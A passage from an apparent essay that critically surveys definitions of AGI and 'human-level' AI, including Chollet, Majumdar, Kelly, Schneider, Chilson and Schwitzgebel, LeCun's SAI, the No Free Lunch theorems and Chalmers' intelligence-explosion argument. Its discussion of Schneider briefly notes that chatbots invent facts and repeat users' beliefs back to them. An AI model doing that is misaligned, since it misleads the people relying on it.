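A test is more difficult the less it resembles what the system has already encountered. Priors are the relevant knowledge the system had before it began to learn, and experience is the information it gets from practice. Suppose two systems reach the same standard at a new game with a difficulty of 100. One has priors of 10 and needs 40 units of experience, so its credit is 100 / (10 + 40) = 2. The other also has priors of 10 but needs 990 units of experience, so its credit is only 0.1. If the makers of the first system had actually built in 960 units of knowledge about the game, rather than 10, its credit would also be 0.1.

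Chollet's definition takes into account how efficiently a skill was learned, which achievement alone does not show. Most people would be more impressed by a student who learned a language in three months than by one who took ten years to reach the same level. His definition can therefore give a different result from others for the same machine. A language model that outperformed people at most paid work would meet the definition in OpenAI's charter, but if it had needed thousands of lifetimes of reading to get there, Chollet could still consider it less intelligent than a teenager.

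His definition leaves open which tasks to include in the average and how much weight to give each one. If one system learns board games efficiently and languages inefficiently, and another does the reverse, the weights determine which one scores higher, as they did for agents A and B.

The choice of priors is harder still. People start life with a brain that evolution has shaped over hundreds of millions of years. If that history counts as experience, people look like very slow learners. Chollet treats it as a prior. For a fair comparison, he would give machines roughly the knowledge that people have from infancy, such as the basics of number and geometry, and the understanding that objects persist and that some things act with a purpose. He built the ARC puzzles on this principle. His full version also measures priors and experience by the lengths of programs, so it needs a reference machine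 too.

Chollet openly uses people as the point of reference. He thinks human intelligence is specialised for human life, and that a test of machine intelligence should cover the range of tasks people can learn. That makes "human-level" much easier to define than it is in Legg and Hutter's theory. But the definition depends on choosing human tasks and human priors at the start, and someone interested in other tasks could reasonably choose differently.

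### Which humans, and which tasks

Even if everyone agreed on what intelligence is, "human-level" would need a comparison group. Majumdar (2026), in *The Relativity of AGI*, objects that people differ greatly in education, culture and the tools they use, and that there is no standard person to compare a machine with. He adds that people aren't general problem solvers. They do well at what their surroundings have prepared them for and fail at large sums that any computer can do easily.

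The term "human-level" doesn't specify which people a system is being compared with. Most adults can't translate Finnish or interpret an X-ray, so a system that handles both moderately well is better at them than a typical adult but worse than a professional. This ambiguity is fairly easy to fix, because anyone making a claim about human-level AI can state which group they mean.

The choice of tasks matters more. Suppose a system succeeds at 95% of office tasks and 20% of physical ones, while a person succeeds at 80% and 90%. If 90% of the tasks are office tasks, the system succeeds at 87.5% overall and the person at 81%. If only half are office tasks, the system succeeds at 57.5% and the person at 85%. The system is ahead only when office tasks make up more than about 82% of the total. Melanie Mitchell observed that definitions of AGI stopped including physical work. That change made human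 level easier to reach, even for machines that had not improved.

Majumdar builds this dependence into a formal definition. He doesn't ask whether an agent has AGI, but whether it has AGI relative to a set of tasks, a distribution that gives the probability of each task, a way of scoring performance, and a budget of computing, time and other resources. The agent must then meet nine requirements. The simplest is breadth:

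$$\Pr_{\tau\sim D}\big[\Pi(\tau,A)\ge\theta\big]\ge1-\delta$$

Here $\tau$ is a task drawn from the distribution $D$, $\Pi(\tau,A)$ is agent A's score on it, $\theta$ is the pass mark and $\delta$ is the share of failures allowed. With $\delta=0.05$, the agent has to pass at least 95% of the time. The other requirements include learning a new task quickly, benefiting from earlier tasks, combining skills, coping with small disturbances, and accurately judging its own chances of success.

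Majumdar proves some of his claims about this definition, but the proofs often establish less than he claims in the abstract. His central theorem is that an agent can have AGI under one distribution of tasks and lack it under another. His proof puts all the probability first on a task the agent does well, then on one it does badly. This works for the breadth requirement, but it doesn't show that the agent meets the other eight requirements in the favourable case. The gap looks repairable, since an agent that meets all nine but fails at some task would no longer count as AGI if that task were the only one. The result is unsurprising anyway, because Majumdar defines AGI by performance on a distribution of tasks.

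He also claims that an arbitrarily small change in the tasks can destroy AGI, which is too strong. If the definition tolerates 5% failures and the agent currently has none, more than 5% of the probability has to move to tasks it fails before it loses its breadth. Only an agent already close to the limit is that fragile. With a failure rate of 4.9%, a shift of 0.2% would be enough. Majumdar's theorem that no agent can be robust against every disturbance has a similar flaw, because its proof works only if the definition tolerates no failures.

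According to another theorem, no program can always tell from an agent's code whether the agent has AGI. The theorem relies on Rice's theorem, a standard result in computer science about what programs can determine about the behaviour of other programs. Rice's theorem covers programs that may run forever, but Majumdar's agents have to stay within a budget, and if the list of tasks is finite, one could run the agent on all of them. Even if the AGI theorem holds, it only rules out a method that works for every possible agent, so people could still test a particular one.

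Majumdar argues for his broader conclusions, including his complaint about "human-level", but does not prove them. Another of these conclusions is that defining AGI as the ability to solve any problem creates a dilemma. If the problems are unrestricted, they include some that no computer can solve, such as deciding for every program whether it will ever stop. If they are restricted, the definition depends entirely on the restriction. This is a good argument, but few people who talk about human-level AI mean the ability to solve every problem, since people can't do that either.

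Majumdar also calls forecasts of when AGI will arrive "category errors", because no single event turns a system from non-AGI into AGI under every distribution of tasks. But a forecaster can name a distribution. "By 2035, a machine will pass 95% of the tasks in this list, at no more than a professional's cost" is a prediction that could turn out true or false. This is consistent with Majumdar's claim that timelines lack formal meaning when they leave the tasks and the scoring unspecified. OpenAI's phrase "most economically valuable work" partly specifies the tasks, though it would cover different ones in a farming country and in a financial centre. Majumdar's argument supports stating the tasks much more strongly than it supports abandoning the idea of AGI.

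### Six traps, with or without a definition

Some critics care more about how pursuing AGI affects the field than about whether AGI can be defined. In *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research*, presented at the International Conference on Machine Learning, Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues (2025) describe six "traps" that they think the goal makes worse. They avoid defining AGI themselves, and they don't see disagreement over a concept's meaning as a flaw. Researchers also disagree about privacy and fairness, and debate over what privacy means has helped the concept adapt to new technology.

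None of the six traps requires intelligence to be impossible to define. The *illusion of consensus* depends most directly on disagreement. Because everyone uses the term AGI, people assume they share a goal when they don't. The remedy is for people to state what they mean, and Blili-Hamelin and colleagues acknowledge that Meredith Ringel Morris's team at Google DeepMind did this when it set out the competing definitions.

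Blili-Hamelin and colleagues describe a trap they call *supercharging bad science*, in which vague goals let researchers interpret almost any result as a success. They cite a paper that treated a model's ability to link objects to their visual surroundings as evidence of "imagination", and they complain that researchers present exploratory work as if it had tested a hypothesis. Researchers can avoid much of this by defining their terms for a single study, even if nobody else adopts the definitions.

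Testing would suffer most if intelligence were truly impossible to define. Scientists ask whether a test measures what its name suggests. If "intelligence" referred to nothing definite, no intelligence test could pass that check, however carefully researchers worked. If they only disagreed about the definition, they could still check a test against each one separately.

*Generality debt* is the habit of calling a system general to put off deciding what it is for. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues compare this delay to shortcuts in software that take more work to fix later. They list eight meanings of "general" in machine learning, including success at many tasks, success at tasks that were not in the training data, and the ability to handle many kinds of data. The problem arises when developers fail to choose among these meanings, even though several are available.

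*Presuming value-neutrality* means treating a goal as purely technical when it contains judgements about what is worth having. Legg and Hutter's formula is one example. Leike and Hutter's results lend this some support, because they show that somebody has to choose the formula's weights by choosing a reference machine, although that choice need not express anyone's politics. People who agreed completely could still make this mistake, since a whole profession can share a value without noticing it. But a concept that contains values can still be usable, as "health" is in medicine.

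A clear definition doesn't prevent the *goal lottery*, in which luck or money leads a field to adopt a goal it can't justify on its merits. Microsoft and OpenAI reportedly defined AGI as \$100 billion in profit, which is very precise, but Blili-Hamelin and colleagues cite it as a departure from OpenAI's public definition. They similarly criticize chasing top benchmark scores, which are exact targets but often poor measures of how useful a system will be.

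The last trap, *normalized exclusion*, concerns who gets to set the goals. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues say that AI research leaves out many of the communities it affects, ignores knowledge from other disciplines, and increasingly depends on computing that only a few companies can afford. They argue that AGI makes this worse because its advocates expect one system to replace experts in every field. This problem is not about definitions, since a project to simulate the world's climate in minute detail could have an exact goal and still be open only to the few institutions with large enough computers.

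The paper gives many examples of each trap, but it doesn't compare researchers who pursue AGI with similar researchers who don't. Several of the problems clearly predate the current enthusiasm for AGI or are common outside it, as the co-authors accept. They claim only that pursuing AGI makes these problems worse, and without a comparison it is hard to tell by how much.

They also consider the reply that researchers should keep the goal and define it better. They can't rule out that this would work, but they reject it for reasons that would apply even to an excellent definition. They want the field to have many specific goals instead of a single grand one, and they think the term AGI now attracts hype however carefully anyone defines it. These arguments are about how to organise research and talk to the public. Someone could accept both and still think that human-level AI is meaningful to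 measure, just as an economist can measure national income without wanting a government to maximise it.

If the field must have a single goal, Blili-Hamelin and colleagues suggest supporting and benefiting human beings. People disagree about what benefits them at least as much as they disagree about intelligence, so the researchers argue that everyone affected should help decide what the goal means through open and democratic debate. The same process could settle which people and tasks should count when someone claims that a machine has reached the human level.

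## The case that AI cannot simply "surpass humanity"

Even if people agreed on which tasks should count, they might still be unable to say whether a machine had surpassed humanity, because it could be far better than people at some of those tasks and far worse at others. The usual picture of AI passing the human level excludes this possibility because it places every person and machine on a single scale from less to more intelligent. Several critics reject the idea of such a scale, and they could do so even if everyone accepted the same definition of intelligence.

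### The ladder and its critics

Siegel calls the usual picture of AI, in which technology advances along a continuum of better and better intelligence until it surpasses every human intellectual ability, the "Great AI Myth". In Forbes, he blames three fallacies for its popularity. Two are mostly wishful thinking. People hope that a single invention could solve all the world's problems at once, which the machine learning executive Richard Heimann calls the single solution fallacy. They also treat science fiction as evidence of what is plausible because some of it has come true. Siegel finds his iPhone very "Star Trek" but doesn't expect teleportation to follow. Someone could avoid both mistakes and still believe that minds can be ranked on a single scale.

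The third, the intelligence-spectrum fallacy, does concern the ladder. It is the inference that because machine learning keeps getting better, it must be getting smarter overall and therefore approaching AGI. The truck recogniser's better score, for example, did not show that it was smarter overall. Siegel's point has less force when successive versions of one system improve at law, programming and physics together. Anyone can see that such an improvement is broad without assuming a spectrum, although it may not extend to untested tasks.

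In his Technium essay *The Myth of a Superhuman AI*, the technology writer Kevin Kelly (2017) uses examples from zoology to argue against the idea of a ladder of intelligence. If intelligence were one quantity, he argues, scientists should be able to rank a parrot, a dolphin, a squirrel, an octopus and a gorilla, but they have no measurement that does this. A squirrel can remember where it buried several thousand acorns, far more than any human could, but much of its other thinking is weaker than ours. Kelly thinks the ladder is a relic of the old belief that evolution climbs from fish to humans. Every living species has an equally long line of ancestors, so cockroaches are as highly evolved as people.

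Kelly's comparison with evolution proves less than he wants, because equally evolved animals can still differ in ability, as a cheetah and a tortoise do in speed. His better evidence is that animals excel at different kinds of thinking, and there is no agreed way to combine them into one overall measure.

Kelly expects AI systems to exceed people in many ways, but he doesn't think any single system will be better than people at everything they do. Two centuries after the industrial revolution, machines as a class can outrun and outlift us, yet no single machine beats an average person at every physical activity. He attributes this to an engineering rule that improving a design for one purpose makes it worse in some other way, so a machine that does everything will do each task worse than a specialised one. He would call AI systems that exceed us in many ways "extra-human" rather than superhuman.

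But a general-purpose machine could lose to specialised machines and still outperform people, just as a decathlete would lose to a champion sprinter and a champion javelin thrower but could beat an average adult in all ten events. And if specialised machines between them outperform people at everything, an employer who can use all of them may not care that no single machine does.

### Ahead on every task

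Kelly's most quoted claim is that intelligence has more than one dimension and that "smarter than humans" is therefore meaningless. *Multiple Intelligences, and Superintelligence*, a reply on Princeton's CITP Blog, takes no position on whether intelligence has several dimensions but rejects the conclusion. It gives the example of playing centre field in baseball, which takes several skills, including running, throwing and hitting. Every major-league centre fielder is much better at the position than the blogger, because each is far better at all of those skills.

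An example with numbers shows when this reply works. Suppose an AI system and a person each do three tasks, marked out of 100, and somebody combines the marks into a weighted average:

| | Task 1 | Task 2 | Task 3 | Equal weights | Weights 0.4, 0.4, 0.2 | Weights 0.2, 0.2, 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 95 | 90 | 40 | 75 | 82 | 61 |
| Person | 70 | 75 | 80 | 75 | 74 | 77 |
| Improved AI | 95 | 90 | 85 | 90 | 91 | 88 |

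With equal weights, the original AI and the person tie at 75. Giving more weight to the first two tasks puts the AI ahead, and giving more weight to the third puts the person ahead. If the weights are $w_1$, $w_2$ and $w_3$, the original AI's lead is

$$25w_1+15w_2-40w_3$$

which can be positive, negative or zero. Nothing in the marks determines which weights are right, so Kelly's complaint is fair in this case.

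Raising the AI's third mark from 40 to 85 changes the formula to

$$25w_1+15w_2+5w_3$$

Since the weights add up to 1 and none is negative, the improved AI leads by at least 5 points whatever the weights are. It has surpassed the person at these tasks, and we can establish that without putting the two on a single scale. Because the AI is ahead on every task, the result doesn't depend on how the tasks are marked either. We don't need to assume that ten marks on one task are worth ten on another, as we would have to assume to take an average.

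The standard is strict. If the AI scored 78 instead of 85 on the third task, someone who cared only about that task could still rank the person first. But the person would come out ahead only if the third task carried more than 88% of the total weight, and few people would defend such a weighting.

Someone also has to choose the list of tasks. A commenter on the Princeton post objected that everybody knows which skills a centre fielder needs, but nobody understands the components of intelligence as well. Adding one more task to the list could remove the improved AI's lead. If the list included every environment that a computer can simulate, then by Leike and Hutter's result no agent would be ahead of another in all of them. A claim that AI has surpassed people therefore needs a limited range of tasks, such as the "domains of interest" in Bostrom's definition of superintelligence.

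The claim can be true within such a range of tasks, so the dispute becomes whether any AI system will overtake people on every task in it. A CITP Blog post says machines will almost certainly surpass us eventually, but gradually, in one dimension after another, with no single moment when they reach our level.

### Savant systems

In *From LLMs to the Global Brain*, the philosopher Susan Schneider (2024) describes today's chatbots as "savant systems", with extreme abilities and serious deficits compared with people. They can write ten pages in seconds and draw on much of the internet to answer a question. They also invent facts and tend to repeat users' existing beliefs back to them, which most adults don't routinely do. Schneider still regards them as general intelligences because they combine information from many subjects and respond flexibly to new situations, as dogs and octopuses do.

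Schneider separates this kind of generality from what she calls strict AGI, which matches the abilities of a normal human. She thinks AI could skip strict AGI, though many writers assume that AI must reach it first and will then improve itself into superintelligence. To match people exactly, a chatbot would have to lose its superhuman abilities as well as its deficits, and no company has a reason to make its product slower and more forgetful. If it lost only its deficits, it would go directly from savant to superintelligence.

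The improved AI in the table took this route. It went from a mixture of high and low marks to a lead on every task, and its marks were never the same as the person's. Schneider worries that anyone waiting for a humanlike machine as a warning sign could miss what is already happening. She isn't certain that superintelligence will arrive, since AI might always be deficient at something, such as reasoning about morality or emotions. She objects to the expected order of events, and someone who believes in a single scale could accept that objection. On such a scale, a system would pass through the overall human level, but its strengths and weaknesses could be quite different from ours.

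### Strange intelligence

In *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026), philosophers at the University of California, Riverside, go further and deny that there is any such overall level to pass through. They argue against what they call the linear model, in which all intelligent beings can be ranked, at least roughly, from less to more intelligent. Because the model is about ranking rather than speed, even a forecast that intelligence will grow exponentially assumes it, since the forecaster has to plot intelligence on one axis of the graph.

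They object to using "human-level" as a mark on this scale, partly because people tend to move the mark when machines reach it, as happened after computers mastered chess. The mark also favours whatever our species happens to be good at. People learn languages easily but find abstract logic hard, and by a dolphin's standard we could do badly because we can't communicate by echolocation. Apes presumably have general intelligence despite being bad at spelling, so they could just as well be the standard.

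Chilson and Schwitzgebel then imagine someone trying to build a proper scale. The builder would list every type of cognitive task, give each a weight, score a system on all of them and combine the scores, perhaps with a formula that heavily penalises gross incompetence at something important. A system might score 3.56 for intelligence under Model X, but there would always be a Model Y, about as plausible, that gave a very different answer. The original AI in the table, for example, beats the person by 8 points under one set of weights and loses by 16 under another.

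The choice of weights would matter less if there were one underlying ability for the models to measure, but Chilson and Schwitzgebel doubt that there is. Picking out the objects in a cluttered room takes very complex processing, but it isn't clear that this and solving verbal puzzles are part of a single ability. In people, skill at the puzzles in IQ tests may correlate with a wider set of abilities, but that doesn't show that the same is true of machines. Language models already score above the human average on such tests, and Chilson and Schwitzgebel think it would be absurd to conclude that these systems have reached human-level AGI. They accept that a single number loses less information when different abilities are closely correlated, so their case depends partly on how closely the abilities of AI systems are correlated.

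Their argument is strongest when a machine and a person are closely matched. They say that chess programs and self-driving cars are narrower than people "by almost any plausible metric of narrowness", and they trust this comparison because almost all reasonable measures give the same result. By the same reasoning, some machine could one day be more capable than a person by almost any reasonable measure.

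Instead of placing intelligences on a line, Chilson and Schwitzgebel distinguish familiar intelligence from strange intelligence. An intelligence is outwardly familiar if it acts as we do, and inwardly familiar if it does so by the same mental processes. Familiarity comes in degrees. A dog's mind, for example, is more familiar to us than an octopus's. They consider AI the strangest intelligence we have met, because it didn't evolve, has no biological needs and gets its goals from its makers. That seems right about its inner workings, but a language model learns from human writing and in conversation can act far more like us than an octopus can.

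If AI is a strange kind of intelligence, it should make strange mistakes. Researchers can alter an image too slightly for people to notice, yet cause a classifier that labelled the original correctly to get the new one wrong. Ian Goodfellow and colleagues compared such classifiers to a Potemkin village, an impressive front with nothing behind it. But Andrew Ilyas and colleagues found in 2019 that the altered images contain features that people can't see and that classifiers respond to consistently. Chilson and Schwitzgebel conclude that the classifiers are reasoning in an alien way, not failing to reason. People fall for optical illusions, and we don't treat that as proof that they lack general intelligence.

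They warn both sceptics and enthusiasts against generalising from too few tasks. One bizarre failure, such as confusing a strawberry with a toy poodle, doesn't show that a system lacks general intelligence, and one excellent result, such as a high IQ score, doesn't show that it has a broad range of humanlike abilities.

This is good advice, but it doesn't require giving up the single scale. Chilson and Schwitzgebel say that if intelligence were linear, one egregious mistake would show that a system is nowhere near our level. But chess ratings are linear, and a grandmaster who blunders away a queen is still a grandmaster. Someone who believes in a single scale can likewise treat an odd error as a small part of the evidence. Such errors also matter for reasons unrelated to intelligence. A hospital deciding whether to let software read scans unsupervised needs to know how often and how badly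 it fails, whether the cause is alien or reasonable.

Chilson and Schwitzgebel predict that people will probably keep some advantages as long as our architecture differs from AI's. A different architecture is a good reason to expect different strengths, but a weaker reason to expect AI's weakest abilities to stay below the human level. The improved AI leads the person by 25, 15 and 5 points, so it scores higher on every ability even though its profile still differs from the person's.

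### Adaptability as the goal

In *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026) want to replace AGI as the field's goal. Co-author Yann LeCun, a Turing Award winner who formerly worked at Meta, has long disliked the term "AGI". In a talk reproduced in Language Log's *AMI not AGI?*, he said Meta preferred "Advanced Machine Intelligence" because human intelligence is "quite specialized".

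To show how specialised humans are, Goldfeder and colleagues argue that Magnus Carlsen, widely regarded as the greatest chess player ever, is good at chess only by human standards, since programs that play much better are not hard to write. Evolution equipped people for survival, so walking feels easy and chess feels hard, while for computers it has been the other way round. We think of ourselves as general because we can't perceive the tasks that are beyond us.

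Carlsen's defeats show that human ability has a low ceiling in chess. They are weaker evidence about generality, which depends on how many different things someone can learn. One person can learn chess, plumbing and medicine without being the best possible performer at any of them. Goldfeder and colleagues accept that people adapt remarkably well, but only within the range of tasks evolution prepared them for, and they object to calling that range general.

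They also test existing definitions of AGI against three requirements. A definition must describe something feasible, be consistent with the word "general" and allow people to measure progress. They reject Legg and Hutter's definition as infeasible because no system with finite resources could perform strongly in every computable environment. In their view, a definition proposed by Dan Hendrycks and colleagues, which requires the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult, is inconsistent with the word "general" because people aren't general. They say OpenAI's charter definition can't be assessed because testers would need an ever-growing set of tasks.

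The complaint about consistency is mainly about a name. A company could resolve it by dropping the word "general" while keeping the well-educated adult as its standard. Goldfeder and colleagues reply that words matter when they define the goal of a whole field, and that the belief that humans are general has led researchers to aim too low by trying to copy people.

Their alternative, Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence (SAI), can adapt to exceed humans at any task humans can do, and can also adapt to useful tasks they can't. They would measure it by how fast it learns new skills. They don't expect one model to be best at everything, because training on several tasks at once can make a system worse at some of them when the tasks compete for its capacity. AlphaFold predicted protein structures so well because its makers designed and trained it for that job, and they argue that a different AI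 should fold our laundry.

SAI has some of the same faults as the definitions it is meant to replace. "Any task humans can do" is at least as long a list as "most economically valuable work", so testers would still need an ever-growing set of tasks. They would also still need to weight those tasks when measuring speed of learning, as with Chollet's definition. Goldfeder and colleagues also leave open which tasks outside the human range count as useful. Although they reject human performance as the natural reference point, a system qualifies as SAI only if it can learn to beat people at everything people do. Their proposal therefore requires AI to surpass humanity rather than refuting the idea, though different specialised versions could do the surpassing.

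Siegel likes the proposal more than its name. In his Forbes article *AGI Is Infeasible. Instead, Pursue Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, he welcomes the return to specialised systems and calls "adaptable" the gem of the acronym because it emphasizes how quickly a system becomes good at a particular task. But he thinks "superhuman" and "intelligence" sustain the hype that has surrounded AI since the 1950s. He suspects that the new term lets people like LeCun avoid the incoherence of AGI while still attracting investors, and notes that LeCun's new company had just raised \$1 billion.

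### What the No Free Lunch theorem proves

Goldfeder and colleagues support their case for specialisation with the No Free Lunch theorems. The physicist and computer scientist David Wolpert published the first of them, on supervised learning, in the 1990s.

Suppose a spam filter has learned from some labelled emails and must now label two new ones. Without any assumption about how the old labels relate to the new ones, four answers are equally likely: both are spam, neither is, only the first is, or only the second is. Whatever the filter predicts, it gets both emails right in one case, one right in two cases and neither right in the remaining case, so its average accuracy is 50%. A filter that always predicts the opposite has the same average accuracy.

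The general result has the same form. Let $F$ be the set of all possible ways to sort a collection of items into two classes, and let $\mathrm{acc}(A,f)$ be the share of unseen items that learner $A$ gets right when the true sorting is $f$. Then for every learner $A$,

$$\frac{1}{|F|}\sum_{f\in F}\mathrm{acc}(A,f)=\frac12$$

*The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning* (2022) explains that, besides having the same average error, any two learners have each possible level of error in the same number of situations, as the two spam filters did. Wolpert and William Macready proved a similar theorem for search, in which a program looks for the best of many options by trying them one at a time. If a search method does better than random search on some problems, it must do correspondingly worse on the rest.

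These results depend on counting all possible problems equally. Igel and Toussaint show in *Recent Results on No-Free-Lunch Theorems for Optimization* that when every problem in a finite set is equally likely, all search methods have the same average performance if and only if the set is closed under permutation. This means that shuffling the values of the options in any problem always produces another problem in the set. Sets of practical problems are unlikely to meet this condition. For example, shuffling the heights on a map would not produce a realistic landscape, because neighbouring points on real ground usually have similar heights.

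Wolpert (2020), in *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?*, says he never claimed that all problems are equally likely in the real world, and uses that assumption only to compare methods. He warns against dismissing the theorems just because the assumption is false, since its being false doesn't show which method suits our world. Suppose one scientist always picks the learning method that did best on data held back from training, and another always picks the one that did worst. Over all possible problems, the second scientist wins as often as the first. Almost everyone would still follow the first, which shows how much they already assume about the world.

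*The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity* (Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues, 2023) offers evidence that real problems tend to have simple patterns. Almost all the problems that the supervised-learning theorem counts have random labels, with no pattern to learn. The chance that a random string of bits can be shortened by $k$ bits or more is at most $2^{1-k}$, so the chance of shortening one by even 20 bits is less than one in 500,000. Yet Goldblum and colleagues used trained networks to greatly shorten the labels of most of the real datasets they tried. They also rearranged tables of data, on subjects such as airline delays and clicks on advertisements, into images, and networks designed to recognise pictures learned these too. A learner that prefers simple patterns can therefore do well on many real problems.

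Their experiments undermine the inference from "no learner is best at every possible problem" to "each real problem needs its own specialised learner", though they don't show that one trained system can be the best at everything. Goldfeder and colleagues are right that the theorems rule out a learner that excels at every possible problem, but they go too far in treating the theorems as support for the claim that generality is intractable in practice.

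The theorems also do not prevent a machine from surpassing people at everything people do. Such a machine would have to do worse than people on other problems, but those could be patternless ones that nobody will ever want to solve. The theorems apply to the human brain too. Separately, Goldfeder and colleagues argue that a system that spreads finite energy over infinitely many tasks has almost none for each. That is true, but people do only finitely many tasks, and a system can often use what it learns from one, such as reading, in many others.

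### General or universal

Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, disputed LeCun's view before the SAI paper appeared. The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"* reports their public exchange of December 2025. LeCun had said on a podcast that general intelligence does not exist and that people "suck" at chess because they lack the memory to search through many moves. Hassabis replied that LeCun was confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence.

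Hassabis accepts that any finite system has to specialise to some degree in the problems it learns from, as the No Free Lunch theorems imply. By "general" he means that a system's architecture could in principle learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data. He thinks that human brains and large AI models both come close to this, and he calls brains "extremely general". He grants that Magnus Carlsen may not play chess perfectly, but he finds it amazing that people, whose brains evolved for hunting and gathering, could invent chess at all, along with science and the 747.

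Goldfeder and colleagues answer that they aren't confusing the two ideas, because people have neither kind of intelligence. A real brain has little time and memory, so it can handle only a tiny fraction of possible problems, whatever it could do with unlimited amounts of both. They are right about the numbers. A form with ten yes-or-no questions has 1,024 possible sets of answers, so there are $2^{1024}$ different rules for accepting or rejecting a form, a number with more than 300 digits. Nobody could memorise more than a tiny fraction of those rules. Kelly made much the same objection in 2017, pointing out that all computers are equivalent only if you ignore time and memory.

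Both sides are partly right, because they measure generality against different things. Hassabis's "in principle" sets too low a bar, since unlimited time and memory would remove most of the differences in ability that anyone wants to explain. The fraction of all possible rules that people can learn is also a poor measure, because almost all of those rules are arbitrary lists of verdicts that people lose nothing by failing to learn. Hassabis's stronger evidence is the variety of things people have learned to do, including many, such as designing aircraft, for which evolution can't have prepared them directly.

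Hassabis and LeCun disagree less about how far AI has come. At Davos in January 2026, Hassabis said that current systems were "nowhere near" human-level AGI, and LeCun also denied that large language models would lead there, according to Fortune (2026). The Decoder reports that Oriol Vinyals, who co-leads Google's Gemini program, thinks today's models still cannot learn from experience. That ability is close to the adaptability that LeCun and his co-authors want the field to measure.

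### What "superhuman" implies about people

Comparisons of intelligence can also sound like comparisons of worth. Chilson and Schwitzgebel consider what strange intelligence would mean for a machine's moral standing, or whether its interests count for their own sake. If intelligence itself gives a being moral standing, an AI system might have moral standing even if it thinks nothing like us. But intelligence may matter only because, in the animals we know, it tends to accompany something else, such as the capacity to feel. Then a highly intelligent machine might have no moral standing, because a strange mind may have one without the other. So a higher score wouldn't settle how to treat the machine, even if everyone agreed on the scale.

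In *The Danger Of Superhuman AI Is Not What You Think*, the philosopher Shannon Vallor worries more about how the comparison affects people. At a conference in 2023, she asked Yoshua Bengio, another Turing Award winner, why he called AI "superhuman" when it lacks consciousness, empathy and moral intelligence. Bengio replied by asking whether she didn't think her brain was a machine, and why a silicon machine couldn't perform the same computations. His website defines superhuman AI as a system that "outperforms humans on a vast array of tasks".

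Vallor objects that this definition equates being human with completing tasks. Superman is superhuman because he has human qualities, including love, grief and doubt, to a greater degree than we do. We don't call cheetahs superhuman, though they run faster than people. She thinks OpenAI's definition of AGI is worse because it leaves out everything without a market price, such as playing with one's child. People who get used to such definitions may come to see themselves as slow, inefficient machines, a view employers have encouraged since the industrial revolution.

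This objection doesn't depend on whether intelligence has one dimension or many. Even if a machine led on every task in the table, Vallor would still deny that it was more than human. She agrees with Bengio that powerful AI systems are dangerous and need much better governance, but she doesn't think anyone has to call them superhuman to make that case.

The best reply is that measuring a machine by its performance doesn't commit anyone to measuring people that way. A builder can compare how much a forklift and a labourer can lift without reducing the labourer to lifting. Turing's imitation game likewise tested performance and left inner experience aside. Vallor rejects that approach, and in Nautilus she compares thinking without experience to water without hydrogen. But even if she is right, a machine that doesn't think in her sense could still take over someone's job or break into a computer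 network.

Vallor's account of the history is also too simple. She accuses OpenAI of a "bait-and-switch" for changing the goal from matching the human mind to doing economically valuable work, but Nilsson proposed judging AI by whether it could do paid jobs a decade before OpenAI existed. She also gives little evidence that the word "superhuman" has changed how people see themselves, beyond her experience that audiences tend to answer "But so are we" when told that ChatGPT is only a generator of likely language.

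The reply works best for people who choose their words carefully. "This system outperforms professional translators at legal contracts" is a claim about a task, not about the translators' worth. "AI has surpassed humanity" suggests a judgment of people as a whole, which no set of test scores could support.

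## The case for keeping human level as a yardstick

Companies want machines to do work that people do now, so human performance is the obvious, if rough, comparison. Supporters of the yardstick can want to know how far AI has come and still agree that "AI has surpassed humanity" is a careless claim.

### A destination that is clear from a distance

Geoffrey Irving, who has worked on AI safety at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the UK's AI Security Institute, defended human level as a yardstick in 2026 by comparing it to driving to the San Francisco Bay Area. The destination is clear from far away, and people disagree about where it is only once they arrive.

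Many vague words are still useful when we are far from the borderline cases. A driver going from Chicago to the Bay Area has to know to head west, but doesn't have to know whether Santa Cruz counts as part of the Bay Area. The researchers who met at Dartmouth had no agreed definition of intelligence, but they could tell that their machines were far below people at nearly everything. The two dozen definitions of intelligence that Sternberg and Detterman later collected would not have changed that judgment.

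However, if a term with blurred edges is useful mainly from a distance, as the comparison suggests, "human-level" gets less useful as AI improves. Irving himself expects full superintelligence in roughly two to three years, which would mean AI is already near those blurred edges. A government writing a rule for human-level systems at that point would need a boundary, and the comparison doesn't help to draw one.

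Irving's comparison also assumes that the car is in one place. AI systems have some abilities far above the human level and others far below it, so a convoy might be a better picture, with some cars in San Francisco and others still in Nevada. The right direction isn't always obvious from far away, either. Many early researchers thought that chess was on the road to general intelligence, but the Deep Blue system that beat Kasparov could only play chess. The comparison is a good answer to people who demand a sharp definition, but it barely addresses the objection that there is no single scale.

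### The intelligence explosion, restated

Another way to defend an argument about human-level AI is to remove the disputed word and see what is left of the argument. The philosopher David Chalmers did this for the best-known such argument, which the statistician I. J. Good put forward in 1965. Good reasoned that designing machines is an intellectual activity, so a machine that surpassed people at all intellectual activities could design better machines than people can. Those machines could design better ones still, which would produce an "intelligence explosion".

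Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, first states the argument in the usual terms. The first premise is that there will be AI at least as intelligent as an average human. He supports it by arguing that the brain is a machine that people will eventually be able to emulate, and that evolution produced human intelligence without foresight. The second premise is that AI more intelligent than any human will soon follow, because engineers can usually improve a method such as machine learning once it works. The third is that these systems will lead to superintelligence, which Chalmers places as far above the most intelligent human as that human is above a mouse. He adds that disasters or a decision to stop could prevent any of this.

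Chalmers admits that this version assumes intelligence exists and can be compared between systems. To avoid the assumption, he replaces intelligence with two capacities. The first, $G$, is self-amplifying, meaning that systems with more of it are better, at least in proportion, at building systems that have it. The second, $H$, is something people care about, such as the ability to do science or make weapons, and a large enough rise in $G$ brings a rise in $H$. His example of $G$ is programming ability, and his example of $H$ is a specific kind of reasoning.

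Let $G(x)$ be the level of $G$ that a system $x$ has, and $G'(x)$ the highest level of $G$ in anything that $x$ is able to build. People have to be able to build a system that is better at programming than they are, so $G'$ must be greater than $G$ for us. Any advantage in $G$ must also carry over in full to $G'$. For any two systems $a$ and $b$ in the chain that starts with us, if $G(a)>G(b)$, then

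$$\frac{G'(a)}{G'(b)}\ge\frac{G(a)}{G(b)}$$

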